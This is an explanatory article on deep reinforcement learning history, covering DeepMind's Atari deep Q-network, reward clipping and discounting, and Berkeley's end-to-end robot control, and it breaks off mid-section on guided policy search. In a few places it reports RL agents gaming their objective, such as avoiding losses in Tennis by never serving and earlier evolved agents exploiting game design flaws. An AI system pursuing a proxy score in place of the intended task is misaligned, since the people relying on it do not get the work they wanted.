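# Learning to act from pixels: the Atari deep Q-network, end-to-end robot control, and the safety questions they raised

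## Reinforcement learning, screen images and robot control before 2013

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time, without being shown the correct actions. For decades this worked best when a person had first reduced the world to a short list of quantities, such as the positions of pieces on a board or the angles of a robot's joints.

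Between 2013 and 2016 two research groups removed much of that preparation. At DeepMind, a London AI company, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained neural networks to play video games from the screen image and the score (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). At the University of California, Berkeley, Levine, Finn and colleagues trained networks that turned a robot's camera image directly into motor commands (*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, 2015). Such agents also failed in ways that AI safety researchers went on to study: some raised the score without doing the task, some broke when the picture changed slightly, and skills often failed to carry over to a new setting. Knowing how RL works and what the field believed about it before 2013 helps explain why the results surprised people and where the failures came from.

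### Learning to play Pong

Pong is a video game version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores a point when the other misses the ball. On the Atari 2600 console, the first player to reach 21 points wins.

In Pong, the *agent* is the program that controls one paddle. At each time step it receives an *observation*, here the picture on the screen, and chooses an *action*, here a joystick position. It then gets a *reward*, which in Atari research is the change in the game score. In Pong the reward is +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when the agent misses, and 0 otherwise, which is nearly all the time.

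The *state* is the information needed to predict what can happen next. A single screenshot of Pong is not enough, because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore define the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) found that fully predicting even the paddle's position requires knowing the last 18 actions.

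An agent that cared only about the next reward would play badly, since the movement that wins a point comes long before the point. RL agents instead maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

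A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. One way to get a good policy is to learn *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. If the ball is heading for the top corner and only an upward move will reach it in time, "up" has a higher Q-value than "down". An agent with correct Q-values can pick the action with the highest one without any further planning.

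Let $Q^*$ stand for the correct Q-values. The most the agent can expect from the next state, $s'$, is the Q-value of the best action $a'$ available there:

$$V^*(s') = \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of taking action $a$ in the current state $s$ is then the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state, a relationship known as the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^*(s')\,\right]$$ The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the possible outcomes of the next step.

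The equation also gives the agent a way to learn. Suppose the agent moves up and receives no reward, and its best estimate for the next state is 0.8. The value of "up" should then be about 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. If the agent's current estimate is 0.5, the algorithm called *Q-learning* raises it slightly towards 0.792. Over many games, the value of a won point spreads back through the moves that led to it. The agent also has to take some actions at random, or it would never learn what the untried ones are worth.

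The figure of 0.792 depends on 0.8, which is itself only an estimate, so the agent is correcting one estimate with another.

### Why images were hard

In a small problem, the program can keep a table with one Q-value for every state and action, and repeated updates of this kind converge on the correct values. A table is unworkable for images because an Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, each in one of 128 colours, and the agent will rarely see exactly the same sequence of screens twice. The agent therefore needs a way to give similar situations similar values.

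The standard solution was to describe the screen by a list of *features* and compute the Q-value as a weighted sum of them. The program learned only the weights for features that people had designed. Bellemare and colleagues tried several such designs on Atari games. The simplest divided the screen into a grid of 16 by 14 tiles and recorded whether each of the 128 colours was present in each tile, which gave 28,672 yes-or-no features.

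In Pong, a weighted sum of such features gives the paddle the same credit for being in a particular tile wherever the ball is, even though the value of the paddle's position depends on the ball's. A second design therefore added a feature for every pair of the original ones, and cut the colours to eight to keep the number of pairs manageable. A third was meant to detect moving objects and sort them into classes. In the submarine game Seaquest, it correctly grouped the different fish together, but it put the oxygen gauge and the spare-life icon in the same class.

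These methods taught the agents little about playing Pong. The best learner, which used paired features, lost by 19.0 points, while an agent that pressed buttons at random lost by 20.9 on average. A computer could play the game well, since a search program that could try out moves on a copy of the emulator won by the full 21 points.

By then, computer vision researchers had largely replaced hand-designed features with *convolutional networks*, which learn features from data. These networks slide small filters, set during training, across an image. Each filter responds to a particular local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. Further layers combine these responses into larger patterns.

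The obvious next step was to use one of these networks in an RL agent, but Mnih and colleagues list several obstacles. Vision networks learned from large collections of images labelled by people, whereas an RL agent learns from a reward, a single number that is often zero and may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Training methods were also designed for examples that were independent of one another and drawn from a fixed distribution. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and the agent's training data change as it improves and reaches new parts of the game.

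### Backgammon, and the distrust of neural networks

Neural networks had already had one major success in RL. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program whose network estimated the likely outcome of a position. Starting from random weights, the program played against itself and, after each move, shifted its previous estimate towards the new one. This is *temporal-difference* (TD) learning, the family that includes Q-learning. Given only the raw positions of the checkers, a network trained on 200,000 games matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added hand-designed features, and these versions came close to the best human players. In a 40-game session, the former world champion Bill Robertie beat one of them by a single point.

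Others expected to repeat this in other games but mostly could not. Tesauro himself had pointed to reasons why backgammon might be unusually well suited to the method. The dice lead the program into a wide range of positions, so it explores without being programmed to. Games end even when both sides play at random, so the program always receives some reward. Small changes in a position also tend to change the chance of winning only slightly, and a smooth function is easier to learn.

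Pollack and Blair went further in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* and dropped TD learning altogether. Their program added random noise to a network's weights and played the altered network against the original. If the altered network won most of the games, the program moved the original's weights slightly towards the altered ones. After 100,000 rounds, the best players won about 45% of their games against a strong program by Tesauro. Pollack and Blair considered this roughly level with his early results but well short of the final TD-Gammon. The success of such a crude method suggests that TD-Gammon's strength owed much to backgammon itself.

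Boyan and Moore, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found direct evidence of trouble when they replaced the table of values with various approximations on some very simple tasks. In one, the program had to cross a square to reach a corner, and they used a smooth quadratic surface instead of the table. The surface slightly underestimated the number of steps needed from the far corner. In the next round, those underestimates made moving away from the goal look better than it was, which pushed the estimates lower still, and the program ended with a policy close to the opposite of the right one. A neural network failed to settle on another small task, in which a car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed for the next. Sutton (1995), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, got good results on all of their control tasks, but he used sparse coarse coding, a hand-built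 set of overlapping features, so his results gave little support for using neural networks.

The most cited result was a proof by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, that TD learning converges when the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and the program learns from states in the order it visits them. They also showed that both conditions matter.

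Without the second condition, learning can diverge, meaning that the weights grow without limit. This is a problem for Q-learning, which learns about the best possible play from data gathered while the agent plays some other way.

For the case without the first, they built an example with only three states and no costs, so the right prediction is zero everywhere. Their estimator has one adjustable number, and the predictions it can express lie along a spiral that winds outwards from zero. Each update aims at a target closer to zero than the current prediction. But the target lies off the spiral, and the point on the spiral nearest to it is further out than the current prediction, so each update makes the prediction worse.

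Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example is a weaker case against neural networks than its reputation suggests. They called it "somewhat contrived" and said it was unclear whether neural networks could diverge in this way. It also concerned predicting costs under fixed behaviour, with no choice of actions. Still, a proof in favour of weighted sums of features and a string of disappointing experiments with neural networks were enough to steer most researchers towards weighted sums for about the next fifteen years. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that people generally thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that the master's theses of "stubborn students" had confirmed it.

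### The Arcade Learning Environment

Such arguments were hard to settle partly because researchers tested their methods on a few small problems, often of their own making. Bellemare and colleagues addressed this with the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), free software that wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, so that a program can play dozens of commercial games through one interface. Game designers had made these games to challenge people, not to suit a researcher's algorithm.

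The agent sees a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, refreshed 60 times a second. It has up to 18 actions, made up of nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. Its reward is the change in score. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed, so an agent can practice a great deal in a day.

Along with the software, Bellemare and colleagues proposed that researchers tune their method on a few games and then test it, ideally only once, on games they had not used before. They tuned on five games and tested on fifty others that they had drawn at random from a longer list. The object-detecting features did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest, a weakness that testing only on the tuning games would have missed.

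This test measured whether the same features, learning rate and other settings would work across different games. For each new game, the agent started from scratch, trained for 5,000 episodes, and was then tested on 500 more episodes of the same game. The test did not measure whether an agent trained on one game could play another, or could cope with a changed version of its own.

Using the score as the reward was also a convenience, and its limits showed early. In Tennis, an agent can avoid losing points by never serving, so the ALE lets the experimenter end an episode after a set time. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, doing nothing scored 0, while the best learning agent averaged −13.1. Bellemare and colleagues were wary of using human scores as a yardstick, partly because people often play without trying to maximise their score. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier agents, produced by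 simulated evolution, that exploited design flaws in several of the games.

### Robots that see first and act second

Roboticists also relied on a form of hand-designed features. Usually, a vision system locates the relevant objects in the camera image, and a separate controller uses their positions to decide how to move. If the task is to put a cap on a bottle, the vision system reports the bottle's location, and the controller moves the gripper there without using the image itself.

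Where learning was used, it generally handled one step in this chain. As Levine and colleagues describe it, the learned policy took its input from an existing vision system and often sat on top of a hand-designed controller, such as one that pushes each joint harder the further it is from its target angle. This division makes faults easier to trace, because when the robot misses the bottle, an engineer can check whether the position estimate or the movement was wrong. But the vision system did not improve as the robot practised. A one-centimetre error ruins some tasks and makes no difference to others, yet the robot's results were not used to adjust the position estimates, and any errors in them passed to the controller. *Visual servoing* linked vision and control more closely by steering the robot according to how chosen points move in the camera image, though in most versions a person still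 had to choose the points and design the controller.

A few earlier systems had learned to act from images. ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau presented in 1989, was a small neural network that steered a vehicle from pictures of the road. It learned from examples of correct steering rather than from reward. In *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2010), Lange and Riedmiller applied RL to both synthetic and real images. They first trained a network to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them, then ran RL on those numbers. The task played no part in training the compression network. In a game like Pong, where the ball covers only a handful of pixels, such a network could rebuild almost the whole screen correctly and still omit the ball.

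## 2013–2015: the deep Q-network learns Atari games from pixels

Lange and Riedmiller had trained their compression network separately from the task, but Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained vision and value estimates together. Their network takes in screens and outputs Q-values, and its filters are trained only to make those Q-values better predict future reward. If the ball matters to the score, an estimate that ignores it will be wrong, and correcting the error pushes the filters towards detecting it.

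They called this a deep Q-network (DQN) and tried it on seven games in 2013. In February 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* in *Nature*. They described a larger version with steadier training and tested it on 49 games.

### From the screen to Q-values

In 2013 the group converted each screen to shades of grey, shrank it, and cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels that roughly covered the playing area. They cropped only because their image-processing code required square inputs. In 2015 they scaled the whole screen to 84 by 84 instead. Both versions reduced the screen from 33,600 pixels to 7,056. Dropping colour also removed information that earlier methods had used. In many Atari games, each type of object has its own colour, so a program with a separate channel for each colour starts with something close to a labelled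 map of the objects.

The network receives a stack of the last four pictures, 28,224 numbers in all, in place of the full history of screens and actions. The stack captures movement. Mnih and colleagues report that stacks of three or five pictures also work.

To save computing time, the agent looks at only every fourth screen and repeats its last action on the three in between. It makes 15 decisions a second and plays about four times as many games with the same amount of computation. The lasers in Space Invaders blink, and they were always dark on the screens the agent saw. More training would not have helped, because the lasers were not in the data. In 2013 the group switched to every third screen for Space Invaders, the only setting they changed between games. In 2015 they went back to every fourth screen for all games, but gave each pixel the higher of its values on the current screen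 and the one before. This also captures objects that appear only on alternate screens because the console can draw only a few at once.

The stack of pictures then passes through these layers:

| Layer | 2013 network | 2015 network |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 16 filters of 8 × 8 | 32 filters of 8 × 8 |
| Second convolution | 32 filters of 4 × 4 | 64 filters of 4 × 4 |
| Third convolution | none | 64 filters of 3 × 3 |
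| Fully connected | 256 units | 512 units |
| Output | one Q-value per action | one Q-value per action |

Each filter in the first layer covers all four pictures, so it can respond to an edge's movement as well as to the edge itself. After every layer but the last, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that step, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The fully connected layer combines the filters' responses from across the screen, which lets the network relate the paddle's position to the ball's. These layer sizes give the 2015 network about 1.7 million adjustable weights and the 2013 network about 0.7 million, nearly all in the fully connected layer.

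Some earlier designs took both the state and the action as input, so the program had to run the network once for each action. DQN has a separate output for each action (4 to 18, depending on the game), so a single run gives all the Q-values.

The agent follows a rule called *epsilon-greedy*: with probability ε (epsilon) it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training starts with ε at 1, so play is entirely random. Over the first million frames, ε falls steadily to 0.1, where it stays. This is a crude way to explore, since random button presses rarely produce a long, purposeful sequence of moves.

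### Experience replay

Basic Q-learning uses each step of play once, as it happens, and then discards it. This can cause two problems when training a neural network. Consecutive frames are similar, so they push the weights in nearly the same direction, and the data shift whenever the agent's behaviour does. If the agent favours moving left, most of its data will come from the left of the screen. If an update then makes it favour moving right, the data will shift to the right as well, and the network may swing back and forth or settle on a poor strategy.

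*Experience replay* trains the agent on stored past steps, so that what it learns from is not tied to what it is doing now. The program records the state, action, reward and next state at each step, and keeps the latest million frames. For each update it draws 32 records at random, so one batch may mix moments from many games played under many versions of the agent's policy. The program can also use each record several times, and so learn more from the same amount of play.

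As Mnih and colleagues note, Long-Ji Lin had already combined replay, Q-learning and a simple neural network in 1993, though Lin's program worked from a short list of quantities rather than images.

Replay also has a theoretical drawback. DQN learns its features and shuffles its experience, so it meets neither condition of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's convergence proof. However, the group saw no divergence in any of their 2013 experiments, and the average predicted Q-value rose smoothly even while the score fluctuated from one test to the next. DQN could still diverge on other problems, but after these results the lack of a guarantee was a poor reason to avoid neural networks.

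Every step in the memory has the same chance of being drawn for a training batch, so a rare breakthrough is no more likely to come up than a routine moment. The memory also discards it once a million newer frames have arrived. The group suggested drawing more often from the steps the network could learn most from, but did not do so.

### One update with numbers

For each record in the batch, the program compares the network's current estimate with a target built from the Bellman equation. The 2015 version minimises this loss:

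$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's current weights and $\theta^-$ for an older copy of them. The average runs over records from the replay memory.

Suppose one record comes from a rally in Pong. The agent moved up and received no reward. The network's current Q-value for that move is 0.70, and the best Q-value in the next state is 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.99:

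- the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.7425;
- the error is 0.7425 − 0.70 = 0.0425.

The program then changes all the weights slightly to bring 0.70 closer to 0.7425. It does this for the 32 records together, then moves on to another batch.

When a record marks the end of an episode, the target is just the reward, because there is no next state to value. In 2015 the group also ended training episodes whenever the agent lost a life. A fatal move then has no future value, so the network can learn to avoid it even in games that never subtract points. This required the emulator to report the number of lives left in addition to the picture and the score.

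### The target network and error clipping

Raising one Q-value in a table leaves all the others unchanged, but raising one in a network changes others as well. Because the next screen looks almost the same as the current one, an update that raises the current screen's estimate tends to raise the next screen's too.

Suppose the update above raises the current estimate from 0.70 to 0.71 and also raises the best next value from 0.75 to 0.76. The new target is 0.99 × 0.76 = 0.7524, so the error is 0.7524 − 0.71 = 0.0424, hardly smaller than before. If this keeps happening, the values can climb without any reward to justify them.

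In 2015 Mnih and colleagues therefore computed targets with a separate *target network*, a frozen copy of the main one. In the example, the frozen copy still gives 0.75 for the next state, so the target stays at 0.7425 and the error falls to 0.0325. After a fixed number of updates, the program replaces the frozen copy with a new one. Between replacements the targets are a little out of date, but they stay fixed long enough for the network to approach them.

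They also limited the error to between −1 and 1. With a squared loss, an error of 5 pushes on the weights five times as hard as an error of 1, so one surprising moment could disrupt what the network had learned elsewhere. *Error clipping* makes both errors push equally hard.

Neither change deals with the bias that comes from using the highest estimated action value. If several actions are equally good but the estimates are noisy, the highest estimate is probably too high, and Q-learning spreads that error to earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reported that DQN sometimes substantially overestimated its action values.

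### Which parts mattered

To find out how much replay and the target network contributed, the group switched them off separately and together on five games. They trained each version for 10 million frames at three learning rates and reported the highest average score it reached. They also tried a weighted sum of the pixels in place of the deep network. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, of a Stanford course on RL, tabulates the scores:

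| Game | Deep network alone | With target network | With replay | With both | Weighted sum, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Replay made the larger difference in four of the five games. In Breakout, it raised the score from 3 to 241, and adding the target network then increased that by about a third. The exception was Seaquest, where the target network alone did better than replay alone, and the two together scored about three times as much as either.

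Brunskill compares the weighted sum with the deep network alone and remarks that using a deep network sometimes hurt performance. The comparison is unfair because the weighted sum was trained with replay and a target network, while the deep network was trained with neither. When trained the same way, the deep network outscored the weighted sum in every game, by 317 to 3 in Breakout. Good results required both the deep network and the training method.

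Each score is the best that version reached over many tests, which inflates all the scores, and five games are a small sample. Still, the gaps in Breakout and Enduro are far too large for these limitations to explain. The group published no such comparison for error clipping and said only that it further improved stability.

### Reward clipping

Score sizes vary widely between Atari games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger errors and weight changes, so a learning rate that suits Pong could ruin training on Ms. Pac-Man.

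The group used *reward clipping* in both versions of DQN so that they could use one set of settings for every game. During training, every gain in score counted as +1, every loss as −1, and no change as 0. They acknowledged that this "could affect the performance of our agent", because clipping removed the difference between large and small rewards.

Clipping can even reverse which of two plans is better. Imagine a game in which the agent has time either to hit five targets worth 10 points each or to hit one target worth 200. Leaving discounting aside:

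| Plan | Game score | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Five 10-point targets | 50 | 5 |
| One 200-point target | 200 | 1 |

A perfect learner would choose the five small targets and give up 150 points, because that choice maximises the clipped reward it received in training. The researchers, however, judged their agents by the unclipped score.

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, including Mnih, point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that clipping makes an agent optimise how often it is rewarded, not how much. They developed a method called Pop-Art that keeps the original rewards and continually rescales the learning targets to a standard size. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent with clipped rewards had no more reason to chase a ghost than to eat a pellet, but the agent learned to hunt ghosts when its rewards were not clipped.

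Clipping did little harm across the Atari games overall. Van Hasselt and colleagues claim only that they could remove it without lowering overall performance, and *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping still gave a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives it tested. The paper's explanation is that collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, suits the way designers built many of these games. Clipping could do much worse on a task where one rare event matters more than many common ones. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later Atari agents that did not clip rewards mostly compressed large values instead, so that 200 points still counted for more than 10.

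Discounting also makes the agent's objective differ from the reported score. The score counts a point in the fifth minute as much as one in the first second, while the agent gives the later point less weight. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats both clipping and discounting as ways of training an agent on a hand-made objective that is easier to learn than the true one. This produces good results when the substitute is a good proxy. DQN's designers chose their substitute objective deliberately and disclosed that they had done so.

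### The seven games of 2013

For the first tests, Mnih and colleagues trained DQN for 10 million frames on each game. They compared its average score with those of random play, earlier methods that computed weighted sums of features, and an expert human player. For the human, they used the median score after about two hours of play on each game.

| Game | Random play | Best weighted-sum method | DQN | Human |
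|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the weighted-sum methods on every game. In Pong, where those methods had barely improved on random play, DQN won almost every point. It also beat the human on Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

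An earlier program, produced by simulated evolution and equipped with a hand-built object detector, scored higher than DQN on Space Invaders, with a best game of 1,720 against DQN's 1,075. However, the evolved program always played the same way, while DQN made one move in 20 at random during tests and had to recover from any bad ones.

The human player scored far higher than DQN on Seaquest, Q*bert and Space Invaders. On Seaquest, DQN more than doubled the best weighted-sum score but reached only 6% of the human score. The group attributed the gap to these three games requiring a strategy that extends over long periods.

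### The 49 games of 2015

The 2015 experiments covered 49 games, all those for which the group could find results from the competing methods. The group chose the settings by an informal search on five of the games and kept them fixed for the rest. This broadly followed the practice Bellemare and colleagues had recommended, except that the 49 include the five tuning games.

Training took 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. The two figures agree if the count includes only the frames the agent processed and leaves out the three skipped after each one.

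To compare different games, Mnih and colleagues converted each score to a percentage on which random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

With the 2013 scores, this formula would give DQN 560% on Breakout and 5.7% on Seaquest. A very high percentage can mean that the agent plays very well or that the human scored little more than random play.

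DQN did better than the best earlier RL methods on 43 of the 49 games. It scored more than 75% of the human level on 29 games, and the group chose that threshold for performance "broadly comparable" to a human's. The "human-level control" in the paper's title therefore describes only those 29 games, and the human tester was still ahead in some of them. DQN's best results relative to the tester came in Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout.

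DQN scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs through underground rooms, avoiding traps and collecting keys. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the first reward. Without a reward, every training target is based only on the network's own estimates, and nothing shows which moves were useful.

Discounting makes distant rewards harder to learn from even when the agent finds them. At 15 decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one minute away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value. Ms. Pac-Man was also among DQN's weakest games. Reward clipping may be part of the reason, though the 2015 results are not enough to separate its effect from other causes.

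The conditions of the comparison were these:

- **The agent** played each game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time, and chose 5% of its actions at random. Each game began with a random number of steps in which it did nothing (*no-op starts*), so that it did not always face the same opening.
- **The human** practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes. The tester used the same emulator at normal speed, without sound, and could not pause, save or reload.

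The sound was off so that the agent and the human tester had the same information. The agent had played each game for more than 400 times as long as the tester, but the tester already had a lifetime of knowledge about balls, walls and enemies. The results show how well DQN plays after very long practice, but not whether it learns as quickly as a person.

The five-minute limit also caps what either side can score in games that a good player can keep going for much longer. A few idle moments at the start change a game little, so researchers soon began to test Atari agents from more varied positions.

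### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. DQN learned to open a narrow tunnel through one side of the wall. The ball then went through it and bounced around behind the wall, destroying many bricks without the agent having to return the ball.

Nobody had programmed this strategy or rewarded the agent for digging tunnels. The agent had the pictures, the score, the number of lives and a set of buttons whose effects it had to discover. In DeepMind's own announcement of the results, *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted".

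The network's value estimate rose as the tunnel neared completion. It was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 when the ball was about to break through, and more than 23 once the ball was through. Clipping makes every brick worth 1, so an estimate of 21 means a discounted total of 21 bricks. The estimate rose before the bricks fell, so the network had already learned to link an almost finished tunnel to the rewards that follow it.

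The agent need not have planned the tunnel the way a person might. DQN has no model of how the ball will move and does not search through possible futures. The ball probably slipped behind the wall by chance in some early games, producing a burst of rewards. Q-learning would then have raised the value of the positions just before the burst, and later of the shots that led to those positions.

The strategy impressed people because a skilled player would do the same. But the training process reinforces whatever raises the score, whether it is a clever tactic or an exploit of a flaw in the game.

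The network's values in other games also showed some of what it had learned. In one Pong rally, all actions had a value of about 0.7 while the ball was still approaching. As the ball came closer, the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would now lose the point, while the value of "up" stayed high. In Space Invaders, the network gave high values both to screens full of enemies and to screens with almost none left, and lower values to half-cleared screens. Full and nearly empty screens look quite different, but clearing the last few enemies brings a new screen full of targets.

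These examples show that the estimates followed the score closely in ordinary play, but not which details of the picture the network relied on or how it would respond if those details changed.

### One algorithm, 49 networks

Kumaran and Hassabis described DQN as the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent" that could learn a wide variety of tasks from raw pixels. This description fits the algorithm, which used the same layers, learning rate and other settings for every game and needed no hand-designed features.

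The group used the same method for all 49 games but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights every time. The network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong, even though both games consist of hitting a ball with a paddle. The group did not test whether knowing one game made it quicker to learn another. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reported the first single agent to exceed the median human score across a set of 57 Atari games.

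### Google's purchase and the reception

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, when the paper on seven games was still the only published evidence for DQN. Google confirmed the purchase but not the price. AFP's report, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cites estimates of $400 million to $500 million, while The Guardian reported £400 million, or about $650 million. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), writing for Reuters, described DeepMind as using general-purpose learning algorithms for simulations, e-commerce and games.

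Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quotes the technology site Re/code, which called the deal in large part an acquisition of talent and said that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it personally. The reports do not show that Google paid this much for the Atari player itself, but the Atari work was DeepMind's best-known demonstration and may have helped to persuade Google that the researchers were worth having.

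The *Nature* paper brought the work to a much wider audience a year later. Walsh (2015), in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, called the work groundbreaking and was most impressed that the program started with no knowledge of bats, balls or lasers. Kumaran and Hassabis hoped the technology would lead to a Google app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe, and to discoveries in climate science, physics and medicine.

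In a more technical assessment in the same issue of *Nature*, *Learning to see and act*, the machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf noted that the main methods were decades old, which made the engineering more impressive. He thought the success might come largely from deep networks' ability to represent complicated functions, given huge amounts of data and computing power. The tests without replay suggest that this is only part of the explanation, since in Breakout the deep network alone scored no better than a weighted sum.

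Schölkopf also asked whether it was enough for an agent to learn statistical associations. An agent that does not know which parts of the picture cause its rewards might develop "superstitious" behaviour, acting on patterns that happened to accompany success. It might also fail if the characters in a game looked or behaved differently. The 2015 experiments could not settle either point, because each network was tested on the same unmodified game it had trained on.

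## 2015: a robot arm learns to turn camera images into motor torques

DQN needed far more practice than a physical robot can get. DeepMind's agents made 50 million decisions per game, or 200 million frames if you include skipped ones, as *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) does. An emulator can run through them quickly, but a real arm cannot, and somebody has to put the bottle back after each failed attempt. The Berkeley robot makes 20 decisions a second, so 50 million would take 29 days of continuous movement.

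*Towards Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Control* (2015) used DQN to train a much simpler arm, simulated in two dimensions, to reach for a target. Even so, training took more than 4 million steps and up to 160 hours.

DQN has one output for each action, which does not suit a robot either. The Berkeley robot's arm has seven joints, and each motor can apply any torque (turning force) within a range. Even if each motor had only three settings, there would be 2,187 combinations.

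Levine and colleagues also used one network to turn pixels into actions, but trained it differently. Their technical report appeared in February 2015, and a longer version followed in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2016. Their robot, a two-armed research model called the PR2, learned each of four tasks in fewer than 300 attempts: putting a coat hanger on a rack, pushing a block through the matching hole of a shape-sorting cube, hooking a toy hammer's claw under a nail, and screwing a cap onto a bottle.

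### A hand-written cost

An Atari game comes with a score, but a bottle does not. The Berkeley group therefore wrote a *cost*, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so the robot tries to make it small:

$$\ell(x_t,u_t) = 0.001\,d_t^2 + \log(d_t^2+\alpha) + 0.01\,\lVert u_t\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $u_t$ is the set of torques, and $d_t$ is the distance between points on the robot's hand and their target positions. The small constant $\alpha$ keeps the logarithm finite when the distance reaches zero.

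The squared distance pulls the arm toward the target from far away. The logarithm rewards precision, because halving the distance lowers it by about the same amount whether the hand moves from 10 cm to 5 cm or from 10 mm to 5 mm. The last term discourages needless force. For the bottle cap, the group added a penalty for turning the wrist faster or slower than a chosen speed.

This cost function measures where the hand is and how it moves, not whether the cap is on. The researchers tested success separately. A cap counted as screwed on if it stayed put when pulled straight up, and a hanger had to stay on the rack after release. These tasks consist mostly of getting the hand to the right place, so distance was a reasonable substitute for success.

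Calculating the distance also requires knowing where the target is. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2021), a review that Levine and Finn co-wrote, calls this a major challenge for robots that learn from images. If the reward also has to come from the camera, engineers may need to build a vision system just to calculate it, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

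### Guided policy search

The Berkeley group's training method, *guided policy search*, uses RL to train several simple controllers, each for one version of a task. It then trains a neural network to imitate them through *supervised learning*, which means learning from examples of the right output.

Levine and colleagues took this indirect approach because learning by trial and error gets harder as the number of adjustable weights grows. They note that methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of how the robot moves, generally struggle beyond about 100 weights. Their network had 92,000, a number that supervised learning routinely handles.

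They also compared guided policy search with rival methods in simulation, using small networks without vision. In one test, a three-part snake had to learn to swim. It swam 2.1 metres after 3,000 attempts with one rival method and 0.5 metres after 4,000 with another. With guided policy search, it needed far fewer attempts to cover such distances.

Guided policy search was a few years old by 2015. *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (2013) describes a version that used good example movements to start the network off, then improved the network using an estimate of its expected return. The 2015 version introduced a difference in inputs. The simple controllers received the exact position of everything, while the network received only the camera image and the robot's own joint readings.

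#### Local controllers that know where everything is

In the cube task, the robot had to push a red trapezoid through the matching hole. During training, the cube appeared at nine positions in a rectangle of 16 by 10 cm, and the program trained a separate *local controller* for each. Every attempt lasted five seconds, or 100 time steps, and the controller had a simple formula for each step:

$$u_t = K_t x_t + k_t + \text{noise}$$

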